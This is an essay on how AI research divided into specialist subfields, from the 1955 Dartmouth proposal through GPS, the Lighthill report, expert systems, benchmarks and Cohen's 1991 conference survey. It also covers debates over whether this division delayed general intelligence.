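# The division of AI research into subfields and what it has meant for work on general intelligence

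## What a subfield is and why its borders might matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with building machines that can perceive, reason, learn, use language and act. It began in 1955 as a proposal for a single research project to reproduce intelligence in a machine. Over the following decades it split into specialisms such as computer vision, language processing and robotics, and most researchers spent their careers in one of them. Comparatively few worked on a machine with the full range of human abilities. General-purpose systems appeared in the 2020s, and a few companies built most of them.

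People disagree about whether the division did any harm. Some think it delayed progress towards general intelligence and left specialists poorly placed to judge what AI as a whole can do or how dangerous it may become. Others think AI specialised as any growing science does.

### Narrow and general AI

McCarthy (2007), who coined the name "artificial intelligence", described the field's ultimate aim in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. He added that many people in particular research areas were "much less ambitious".

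Narrow AI is the usual name for systems built for one task or one kind of task, and for research on such systems. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. Within its limits, it did better than medical students or practising doctors. But its designers had given it concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and none for patients, hospitals or death, so it was useful only to someone with the common sense to supply what it lacked.

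A general method can produce a narrow system. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, written in 2021 by Stanford's AI100 study panel, still classed AlphaGo as narrow. DeepMind's method for producing the program was general, but the program could only play Go.

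General intelligence (AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is the ability of one system to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks about as well as people do. Definitions differ, so whether a system qualifies can depend on which one is used. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured on a scale from 0 to 100% with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems researchers tested in 2025 did not meet the well-educated-adult standard, because they scored well on knowledge but were severely weak at storing long-term memories.

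Some researchers reject general intelligence as a goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans are themselves specialists, good at what evolution required of them. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. Their objection is stronger against the word "general" than against the aim, because a machine as versatile as an ordinary adult would still handle a far wider range of tasks than MYCIN or AlphaGo.

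### What makes a subfield

A subfield is a specialism within AI with its own conferences, reviewers, standard problems and career paths, which reinforce one another. A doctoral student in computer vision trains under a vision researcher and tests ideas on a benchmark, a shared test set with a score that researchers use to compare methods. The student submits the results to a vision conference, where other vision researchers review them. The same people later sit on the panels that award vision grants and on hiring committees. Someone whose work falls between two subfields has to satisfy two sets of reviewers, or finds that neither considers the work part of its field.

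Benchmarks make progress easier to see, but researchers can end up pursuing the benchmark instead of the question it was meant to help answer. McCarthy thought this had happened in computer chess, where competition and commerce had taken precedence over science. He wrote that it was as if geneticists had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them.

Six subfields come up most often in the history of AI:

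- Researchers in computer vision try to recover what is in a scene, and where, from flat images.
- Those in natural language processing write programs that interpret and produce human languages such as English.
- Machine learning is the study of programs that improve from examples or experience.
- In automated planning, the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a given goal.
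- Knowledge representation concerns how to write down facts about the world, usually in some form of logic, so that a program can draw conclusions from them.
- Roboticists build and control machines that sense and move in the physical world.

Official classifications of research use these borders. In its classification of the computing literature, the computing society ACM (1998) put learning, language, robotics and vision under separate headings within artificial intelligence, and had no heading for joining them into one system. On the preprint server where AI researchers post much of their work, the *Category Taxonomy* has an "Artificial Intelligence" category that covers all of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, language and multi-agent systems. That leaves topics such as planning and knowledge representation.

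Filing categories are weak evidence of how researchers behave, since researchers can read across them. A subfield becomes a silo only when its members mostly read, cite and review one another. AI as a whole can be insular in the same way. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the field's debate about general intelligence made little reference to the literature on human intelligence testing, which already had a definition of the term.

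### Fetching a cup

The integration problem is whether parts that researchers developed separately, such as vision, language and planning, can be combined into one intelligent system. It arises, for example, when an owner asks a household robot to fetch a cup.

| What the robot has to do | Where the work belongs |
|---|---|
| Turn the sound of the request into words | Speech processing |
| Work out what the words ask for | Natural language processing |
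| Know that cups are usually in cupboards and break when they fall | Knowledge representation |
| Pick out the cup in the camera image | Computer vision |
| Decide to open the door and move a plate before reaching | Automated planning |
| Drive to the cupboard, reach and grip | Robotics |
| Do it better next time | Machine learning |

Each row is a respectable research topic, but some problems don't belong to any single row. Suppose the vision program puts the odds that an object is a cup at 70%, while the planner, like many textbook planners, accepts only true or false. Whether the robot should act, move closer for a second look, or ask depends on how serious a mistake would be, and neither program has that information. If the only cup in sight is half full and belongs to a guest, the robot could interpret the sentence correctly, identify the object and find a valid plan, and still be wrong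 to take the cup. And if the cup slips, the robot can't learn the right lesson from the accident unless something determines whether the camera, the plan or the grip was at fault.

A better object detector is a publishable result in vision, and a faster planner is one in planning, but neither shows how to combine such parts into a working whole. Roboticists come closest to addressing this because they have to make the whole machine run, though they can often use a solution that suits only one robot in one kitchen. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, that rules out such solutions by requiring a machine to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen.

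A system can also perform poorly even when each of its parts works well. If each of the first six steps works 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the cup arrives only 53% of the time. A related problem arises in measuring general intelligence. An ordinary average would overrate a robot with perfect sight and no grip, because strength in one ability makes up for the lack of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and lower values penalize imbalance more.

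Researchers have approached integration in two main ways. Some designed a cognitive architecture, a fixed overall design for a mind in software, in which memory, learning and decision-making work together. Others trained a foundation model instead of assembling separate parts. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. These researchers relied on scaling, which means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) rather than designing new parts.

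### Why scientists specialise

Specialisation can still help a community of researchers, which can gain when its members do different things even if they all agree on which is best. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule and can use either X-ray photographs or guesswork with toy models. Everyone agrees that an individual has better odds with X-rays, so every chemist, being rational, uses them, and the community never finds the structure if model-building was the only method that would have worked.

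Kitcher put this into algebra. Let the chance that *n* chemists succeed with a method be *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's ceiling, the chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new chemist adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add. With *N* chemists in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is

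*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

and it pays to divide the community whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. Take 100 chemists, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and *k* = 0.1. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 60%. If 53 use it and 47 use the other, the chance is 89%.

Nobody has to order the 47 to move. Kitcher imagined a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize, and supposed that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Each person's chance falls as a method gets more crowded, so some switch to the neglected one. With the numbers above, they settle at 68 and 32, and the community's chance of success is within one percentage point of the best possible. Real scientists also respond to grants, prizes and prestige, and *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes the resulting coordination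 as unplanned.

The mechanism can fail when a method yields little until enough people work on it. A researcher who switches to it alone gains nothing, so a large community can stay stuck on a single method. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Trying to build a complete mind in software is plausibly work that needs many people before it shows results.

Kitcher's model fits AI only in part. The chemists in his example use rival methods on the same problem, and they can all recognise a correct answer. AI's subfields mostly work on different problems and measure progress with different benchmarks. Only one of the chemists' methods has to succeed, but a robot needs every part to work and to fit with the others. Kitcher discussed the division of labour between fields only in his closing remarks, where he noted that the difficulty of retraining may keep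 people from moving to where they would be most useful. He also assumed that scientists know roughly how likely each method is to succeed. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model, and Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of approaches without knowing the payoffs in advance.

Kitcher sees dividing the work as a good strategy. The economist Jones saw specialisation more as a necessity with drawbacks in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must study for longer to reach the frontier or learn a narrower area, and people with narrow knowledge need teams.

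Jones looked for these effects in United States patents, including 2.1 million from 1975 to 1999 that named their inventors. Average team size rose 35% over the period, from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade. To measure specialisation, Jones checked whether people who patented alone had their next patent in a different field. The probability of a switch fell by about 6% a decade.

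Jones also compared fields. He measured how much knowledge an invention rested on by counting the earlier patents in its chain of citations. Where this count was higher, teams were larger and inventors switched fields less often. But age at first invention hardly varied, and was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones's explanation is that people choose between fields as well as between levels of education. Few will study longer for the same expected income, so those who enter a demanding field learn a smaller piece of it.

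The figures describe inventors up to 1999, not AI researchers. The ages come from a quarter of the inventors whose records Jones searched, and that quarter was not a random sample. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against the burden of knowledge* asked whether an ageing population could account for the trends in age and team size. Jones's method weakens that objection for age, since he counted only people whose first patent came between 25 and 35 and found similar trends in narrower age bands. It is harder to answer another point from the same discussion, that a new theory can make much of the old knowledge unnecessary, as happened when chemistry replaced alchemy. Jones himself wrote that a scientific revolution might simplify what newcomers have to learn. If a single method came to serve vision, language and robotics alike, moving between them would take less study.

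Jones's argument gives a reason to expect AI researchers to specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. It doesn't establish whether those teams will recruit from more subfields, since a team could grow by adding only vision researchers, for example.

### Three separate claims

Specialisation is normal and often useful, so a complaint about the division of AI has to be more specific. The complaint has three versions, which need different evidence.

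**The closure claim** is that the subfields are silos. Citation counts offer direct but mixed evidence on this. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that the language, learning and vision communities cite their own work 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, while *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that most subfields have become more open since 2000.

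**The delay claim** is that the division slowed work on general intelligence. Citation counts cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what would have happened without the division. It also presupposes a definition of general intelligence, and a delay would matter little to anyone who agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that specialisation is the better course.

**The risk claim** is that specialists misjudge what AI can do, or how dangerous it is, because each knows only one part of the field. A natural way to test this is to compare their forecasts with what later happened.

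Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, vision and language researchers might never read one another's work, and a company might then train one large model on text and images, using little from either group. If the price of computing power was what held the company back, the division between the two fields caused no delay. And if governments take their advice from people who test finished systems, the division need not make judgements of risk any worse.

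If reviewers in every subfield accepted only papers that raised a benchmark score, no researcher could spend five years on a whole robot without risking their career. General intelligence would then arrive later than it might have, even if researchers eagerly read and used work from every other subfield and everyone judged the state of the art correctly.

Even if ideas circulate freely and work on general systems goes as fast as it can, specialists might still misjudge when machines will match people. A planning researcher may answer from the planning problems she knows best, which are the unsolved ones, and so underrate a system that gets around them by other means. A colleague whose own benchmark has just been solved may make the opposite mistake.

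## From one research programme to many subfields, 1955 to 1995

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working on what they called artificial intelligence. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design a large IBM computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the mathematical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four researchers wanted machines that would use language,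 form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) referred to "the artificial intelligence problem" in the singular and listed seven aspects of it: how to program computers to their full capacity, how to make them use language, how networks of artificial neurons could form concepts, how to measure the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. Language and neural networks later had specialists and conferences of their own, and the size of calculations became a topic in theoretical computer science. Neither vision nor robotics was on the list. The four proposers expected a carefully selected group to make a significant advance on at least one of the problems by working on it together for a summer.

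The group didn't work together much. McCarthy later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that people had come for different periods and had mostly stuck to the ideas they brought. From the start, AI researchers shared a goal and a name more than a way of working.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made the most direct early attempt at a general machine. In 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that kept its method separate from its subject. A user described a problem by giving a starting situation, a goal and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one situation into another. GPS then applied the same procedure to every problem. It is called means-ends analysis, and it has four steps:

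1. Compare the current situation with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look in a table for an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the operator can work in the current situation, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If it can't, make the missing condition a new goal and work on that first, in the same way.

One of the puzzles that researchers gave GPS concerns a monkey in a room with a box and some bananas hanging out of reach. GPS compares the situation with the goal and finds that the monkey is too low, which climbing the box would fix. But the box is in the wrong place, so moving it under the bananas becomes a new goal. The monkey has to be next to the box to push it, so getting there becomes another goal. The monkey can do that immediately by walking, so the plan is to walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb it and grab them. This method of reducing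 the differences between a situation and a goal isn't specific to the monkey puzzle, and by 1969 George Ernst and Newell had used GPS on eleven kinds of task, including simple calculus.

All of these were small problems. If a solver has *n* alternatives at each step and a solution takes *r* steps, there are *n*^*r* paths to consider. Ten alternatives and five steps give 100,000 paths. Twenty steps give 10²⁰, and a computer that checked a million paths a second would need about three million years. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Means-ends analysis reduces it by ignoring operators that are irrelevant to the difference the solver is trying to reduce. If it cut the ten alternatives to two, the twenty-step problem would take about a second, but a sixty-step problem would still take more than 36,000 years.

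GPS also depended on people for much of its apparent generality. Someone had to write down the operators, the kinds of difference, their order of importance and the table that linked differences to operators. This took a few lines for the monkey problem, but nobody knew how to do it for an ordinary kitchen.

Working on one difference at a time can also lead a program to a bad plan. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that first puts A on B has to take A off again to move B. If it first puts B on C, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. The right plan interleaves work on the two goals. It moves C to the table, then puts B on C, then A on B. Planning researchers named this puzzle Sussman's anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, and used it as a test for years.

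In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy counted GPS among several schemes whose inventors believed that any problem-solving ability would fit into them and published predictions based on that belief. He wrote that they were mistaken, though he thought one such scheme would most likely prove adequate in the end. Many of his colleagues concluded that a program needed detailed knowledge of its subject more than a general method.

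### The Lighthill report

McCarthy was reviewing a survey by Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, who had drawn a harsher conclusion. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC PDP-10. The council's chairman asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading, talking and corresponding with researchers. He finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey in 1973.

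Lighthill's opinion may not have been fully independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that the council seems to have had concerns about cost, and cites work by the historian Jon Agar on how strongly the council steered Lighthill beforehand. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) also partly attributes the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems.

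Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted research by its motive and put it into three categories.

| Category | Aim | Examples | Neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people in particular tasks | Reading printed characters, machine translation, factory assembly | Control engineering, computer science |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of the visual cortex, of memory and of how people use language | Neurobiology, psychology |
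| B: the bridge, or "building robots" | Mimic human abilities, and supply ideas to A and C | Hand-eye coordination, stacking blocks on a table top, chess | None of its own |

By "robot" he meant any device or program that mimicked human functions without doing a useful job, which included chess programs. He argued that A and C had clear aims and had made respectable if disappointing progress, but had little to do with each other. Both included work on pattern recognition, for example, but making a machine read postcodes is a different problem from finding out how the brain recognises shapes. He thought that without B, A and C should have separate funding and departments, so whether AI was one subject depended on B.

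Lighthill judged that B had failed. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, and laboratories around the world were disenchanted with hand-eye machines. After twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played like a county club player, and even that skill came mostly from the people who had written the rules for evaluating a position. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed on real problems. Programs succeeded only when their designers put in a lot of human knowledge about one small domain, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion for the failure of broader programs.

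The best counterexample was a recent program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which held a conversation in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands, queried ambiguous ones and answered questions about what it had done. It combined grammar, reasoning and knowledge of the blocks, and Lighthill admitted that it had revived hopes for a unified AI. He praised it at length but counted it as a contribution to the psychology of language. He also pointed out that a large computer had been barely enough for slow conversation about a few blocks.

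Lighthill predicted something close to "fission" over the next twenty-five years. Research in A would tie itself to particular industries, as computer-aided design had already done, and research in C would join psychology and neurobiology. B would lose prestige and then money. He declined to speculate beyond the end of the century, but reported a widely held view that highly general systems with large stores of knowledge were unrealistic before then. That view turned out to be right. His judgement on particular tasks was less reliable. For example, he thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach".

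### Did AI have a subject of its own?

The council printed four responses with the survey, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole exchange online. The responses are mainly about whether category B had a purpose beyond what it contributed to the other two categories.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for basic research, which would look for the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not a mechanism was cheap enough for industry or resembled anything in the brain. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. He wrote that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft design with the study of birds, and that AI was looking for the equivalent science. McCarthy likewise objected that the three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study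 of how to represent information and solve problems. He argued that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

Sutherland also gave a reason for building whole machines. People who give a program a tidy description of a scene have already done much of the work of seeing. Researchers discovered how messy visual information is only when they connected cameras to computers. They then found they couldn't turn a picture into lines, the lines into surfaces and the surfaces into objects in a fixed order, because noise always produced false lines and hid real ones. A program had to use information about likely objects to go back and look for a missing edge. The integration problem therefore arises even within a single ability such as vision. Sutherland saw the same thing in language, where a program can't finish the grammar of a sentence before it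 begins on the meaning.

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill. Sutherland had credited category B with new programming techniques and with the insight about grammar and meaning. Needham replied that several of the techniques were older or had other sources, and that he had met the point about grammar sixteen years earlier in work on machine translation. He mentioned one general result from AI, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about searching efficiently for the shortest path, but doubted there was much more to find. He called "artificial intelligence" a "pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities.

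The survey's critics had a good answer to part of its charge about the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had known about the problem from the beginning, and that they used heuristics, the rules of thumb they put into programs, to reduce it. Lighthill had treated the need for human knowledge as a defeat. McCarthy saw writing knowledge down in a form that a program can use as one of the central problems, and thought researchers would have to make progress on it before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves. But neither he nor Sutherland could show that heuristics would work at large scale, and Sutherland conceded that no one could yet know.

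Some defenders of AI accepted that it should divide. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought AI was valuable chiefly for what it revealed about human thought, and proposed grouping mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology as "cognitive science". Sutherland suggested a single panel to fund basic AI together with formal linguistics and the psychology of thought and language. Michie disagreed, and recommended that one board of the council fund work close to computing and another fund work close to psychology, because people were making important contributions to each kind of work without knowing the other.

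McCarthy ended his review by criticizing his own field. He said too many papers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone made a computer do something new and announced it without explaining how the program worked. He also criticized researchers who worked only on theories that existing mathematics could express. He noted that nobody had written a comprehensive review of AI, and suspected this was because the field was confused about its own approaches and achievements.

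### The effect on British funding

In 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in which Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against Lighthill. The debate did little to help them in Britain, where Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among academics and funders that lasted for almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The recovery began with a meeting in September 1982 that led to AI's inclusion in the Alvey Programme, a large government scheme for computing research. The researchers requested funding for "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead of using the name AI.

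It is harder to say how much of this Lighthill caused. He made no costed recommendations, and the published version of his report left out his comments on particular British projects. The council also received discouraging advice from his opponents. Sutherland wrote that Britain had little first-class basic work in AI, that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million at once would not be profitable. Michie rejected this assessment, but he was defending his own laboratory. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, a later contribution to the argument, describes the choice of Lighthill as in line with British practice for such appointments.

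Historians often treat the survey as the start of the first "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest fell. The term dates from a panel discussion in 1984, and the historian Thomas Haigh disputes applying it to the 1970s. By his count, SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the computing society ACM, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The cuts hurt the largest laboratories, but the number of people interested in the subject grew quickly. Such growth is itself a reason for a field to divide, because several thousand people can't follow one another's work as a few hundred can.

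### Missions and expert systems

American AI depended heavily on the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). In the 1960s, ARPA gave the leaders of a few laboratories millions of dollars and let them spend the money almost as they liked. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the agency to fund only research with a direct military purpose. By 1974, undirected grants for AI were hard to find, and researchers had to promise something specific, such as a battle management system or a self-driving vehicle.

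Some missions need broad research. A self-driving vehicle, for example, needs vision, planning and control at the same time. But a mission with a fixed target can reward a design that will never do anything else. Two of the systems in DARPA's speech understanding programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, came from Carnegie Mellon University. In Hearsay-II, separate modules for sounds, words and grammar posted hypotheses on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could build on or correct them. Harpy instead used one large network of permitted sentences and searched for the best path through it. Harpy came closest to meeting DARPA's goals, but it was harder to adapt than Hearsay-II because its designers had to list the possible utterances in advance.

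Meanwhile Edward Feigenbaum and others at Stanford made detailed knowledge the basis of their method. Their program DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, and even Lighthill had called it an excellent example of success. DENDRAL and MYCIN became the models for expert systems, which combine rules from human specialists with a program that applies them. XCON, which checked and completed computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI.

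Expert systems suited specialists in medicine or engineering better than people who hoped for general intelligence. Most of the labour went into writing the rules, and rules about computer parts are of no use to a doctor. The program that applied the rules could be reused in other subjects, but it was easier to build than the rules were to write.

The boom ended quickly. The market for the special computers on which many AI programs ran collapsed in 1987, after ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. The next year DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI. Companies found that their expert systems cost too much to maintain and made grotesque mistakes in unusual cases. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline from July 1990 about slow growth and "Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry.

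Many researchers then stopped calling their work artificial intelligence and described it as machine learning, informatics, knowledge-based systems or computational intelligence. These names refer to a tool or a part of the problem, and they promise less. Needham had written in 1973 that the sooner people forgot the old label the better. But not all of these researchers were disguising their work. Those in machine learning had been meeting under that name since 1980, when expert systems were still on the rise.

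### Separate conferences

AI had general conferences throughout this period. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence first met in 1969, and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its first national conference in 1980. Most of the specialist meetings began in the dozen years after that.

| Subfield | Meeting | First held |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Annual meeting of what became the Association for Computational Linguistics | 1963 |
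| Machine learning | International Conference on Machine Learning (at first a workshop) | 1980 |
| Computer vision | Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition | 1983 |
| Robotics | International Conference on Robotics and Automation | 1984 |
| Reasoning under uncertainty | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (at first a workshop) | 1985 |
| Neural networks | Neural Information Processing Systems | 1987 |
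| Knowledge representation | Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning | 1989 |
| Automated planning | Artificial Intelligence Planning Systems | 1992 |

Some of these communities formed during the boom, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. They also had different reasons for meeting separately. Language researchers had organised around machine translation before AI had a conference. They had their own funding crisis in 1966, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators.

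Neural networks had been one of the seven topics at Dartmouth. Interest fell after Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of what simple networks could not compute. When researchers found practical ways to train larger networks in the 1980s, they set up a conference that also drew physicists and neuroscientists.

The separation of planning from robotics is easier to follow, because both had been parts of one machine. From 1966 to 1972, a group at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that had a camera and could push boxes through a set of rooms. Its planner, STRIPS, used means-ends analysis and described each action by what had to be true beforehand and what changed afterwards. Planning researchers adopted this notation and mostly tested their programs on written descriptions of blocks, without a robot. As early as 1972, Lighthill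 noted that good theorists were saying research on a robot's reasoning didn't need a physical machine. Roboticists increasingly worked with control engineers on arms and vehicles that had to function in a factory or outdoors.

Much of the research on how people think left AI as well. Longuet-Higgins's term "cognitive science" caught on, a journal called *Cognitive Science* began in 1977, and the Cognitive Science Society held its first meeting in 1979. Psychologists and linguists who used computer models now had an audience that cared whether a program made the same mistakes as a person, while AI researchers usually wanted it to make fewer.

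AI therefore did split, as Lighthill had predicted, but along different lines. Some work moved to industry and some to psychology. However, vision, planning and knowledge representation, much of which he had placed in the failing bridge category, became subfields of AI rather than parts of engineering or neurobiology. Working on several of them in one machine became less common.

### Scores for speech and text

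In the second half of the 1980s DARPA changed how it judged research on speech. It gave every team the same recordings and had a government standards laboratory score the results. The usual measure was the word error rate,

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of words the system got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "fetch the clean cup" and the system hears "fetch a clean cap", there are two errors in four words, a rate of 50%. The formula gives both errors the same weight. Anyone who wants a cup will care only about the second, but the speech team's score depends equally on the two.

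Work on text went the same way. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, teams received the same news reports or military messages and had to fill in forms with facts such as who had attacked whom, and where. From 1991 the organisers scored recall, the share of the correct facts that a system found, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct. That year a team at SRI International entered a program that tried to reason out what each text meant. The next year the team entered FASTUS, which mostly matched patterns of words and phrases. FASTUS did well, and cut the time for a hundred texts from about a day and a half to about twelve minutes. Its designers called this information extraction and distinguished it from understanding.

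They had made a sensible choice, because the task was to fill in forms, and a program designed to understand everything did most of its processing on matters that didn't affect the score. But such choices across a whole subfield can draw people away from the harder question, as McCarthy saw in computer chess.

### What researchers gained

The common tests also dealt with some of McCarthy's complaints. A team could no longer choose its own examples, announce success and leave others to guess how well the program worked. Sponsors could see progress from year to year, and researchers could tell which of two methods worked better. Speech recognition benefited most. Statistical methods that did well in the tests went into commercial products, and by 2001 the market had reached $4 billion.

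Dividing the problem also made it tractable. A doctoral student could not build a mind in four years but could improve a method for finding edges in an image. McCarthy listed the ability to split a problem into "weakly connected subproblems" among what any good problem solver needs, and scientists can reasonably treat intelligence the same way. The disagreement is about how weak the connections are. Speech recognition improved a great deal while researchers mostly ignored meaning, which suggests that some connections can be set aside at first. Sutherland, however, gave examples from vision and language in which one stage depended on knowledge from a later one.

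Hardware also limited what AI research could achieve in these years. Winograd's program needed a large computer for a few blocks on a table, and Shakey worked in specially prepared rooms. A united field with the same machines might have learned more about how to combine the parts, but it is doubtful that it could have produced anything close to general intelligence by 1995.

### Two methods at one conference

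By the end of the 1980s, researchers who still attended the general conferences had begun to worry about what they had in common. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tried to measure this in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991). He used 150 of the 160 papers from AAAI's 1990 conference, leaving out ten that the person reading them had not understood or could not classify.

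Cohen recorded each paper's purpose, which could be to define a formal model, prove theorems, or present or analyse an algorithm or a whole system. He also recorded how each paper supported its claims, including whether it used a realistic example or an abstract puzzle and whether it included repeated trials, comparisons of methods, predictions or negative results.

He hypothesized that two methods dominated AI research and that neither was sufficient for a science of designing intelligent systems. He also hypothesized that the field's familiar faults, such as poor evaluation and a lack of predictions, came from using one method without the other, and that combining the two would remove those faults.

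The counts support the first hypothesis well. Of the 149 papers that fitted his scheme, 104 were model-centred, meaning they dealt with models or algorithms rather than a complete system. Another 37 were system-centred, and eight combined the two approaches. Among the model-centred papers, 76% gave only abstract examples or none. Among the rest, 84% used real-world tasks or simulations of them.

| | Model-centred | System-centred | Mixed |
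|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 104 | 37 | 8 |
| Analysed their own contribution | 79% | 43% | 6 of 8 |
| Made predictions, followed up results, or reported surprises or failures | 22% | 11% | 5 of 8 |
| Demonstrated performance, among papers that described repeated trials | 91% | 36% | 5 of 6 |

People who built large systems for realistic tasks seldom explained or tested them, and most of the careful analysis dealt with puzzles. Only four of the model-centred papers placed a technique inside a larger system. Cohen opened his discussion of the system builders with McCarthy's complaint, "look ma, no hands", which was by then about seventeen years old.

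Cohen's remedy was a cycle that he called MAD, for modelling, analysis and design. Researchers would study the environment in which a system has to work, model how its design and environment affect its behaviour, and build it. They would then predict what it will do, test the prediction, explain any surprises and extend the model to similar systems. No paper at the conference reported all of these activities, but a few came close. Steven Minton and colleagues had asked why a certain neural network was so good at scheduling. They traced its success to a simple rule, which is to change a value so that as few conflicts as possible remain, and worked out a limit on how often the rule would choose wrongly:

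Pr(mistake) ≤ (*k* − 1) e^(−2(*pc* − *d*)²/*c*)

Here *k* is the number of values to choose from, *c* the number of constraints on each choice, *p* the chance that a wrong value breaks any one of them, and *d* the number of choices that are currently wrong. If *k* = 4, *c* = 40 and *p* = 0.5, the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 20,000 when five wrong choices are left. With fifteen left, the model guarantees only that the chance is at most 86%. Its designers therefore concluded that they should start from a nearly correct schedule, and they used the rule to plan payloads for the space shuttle.

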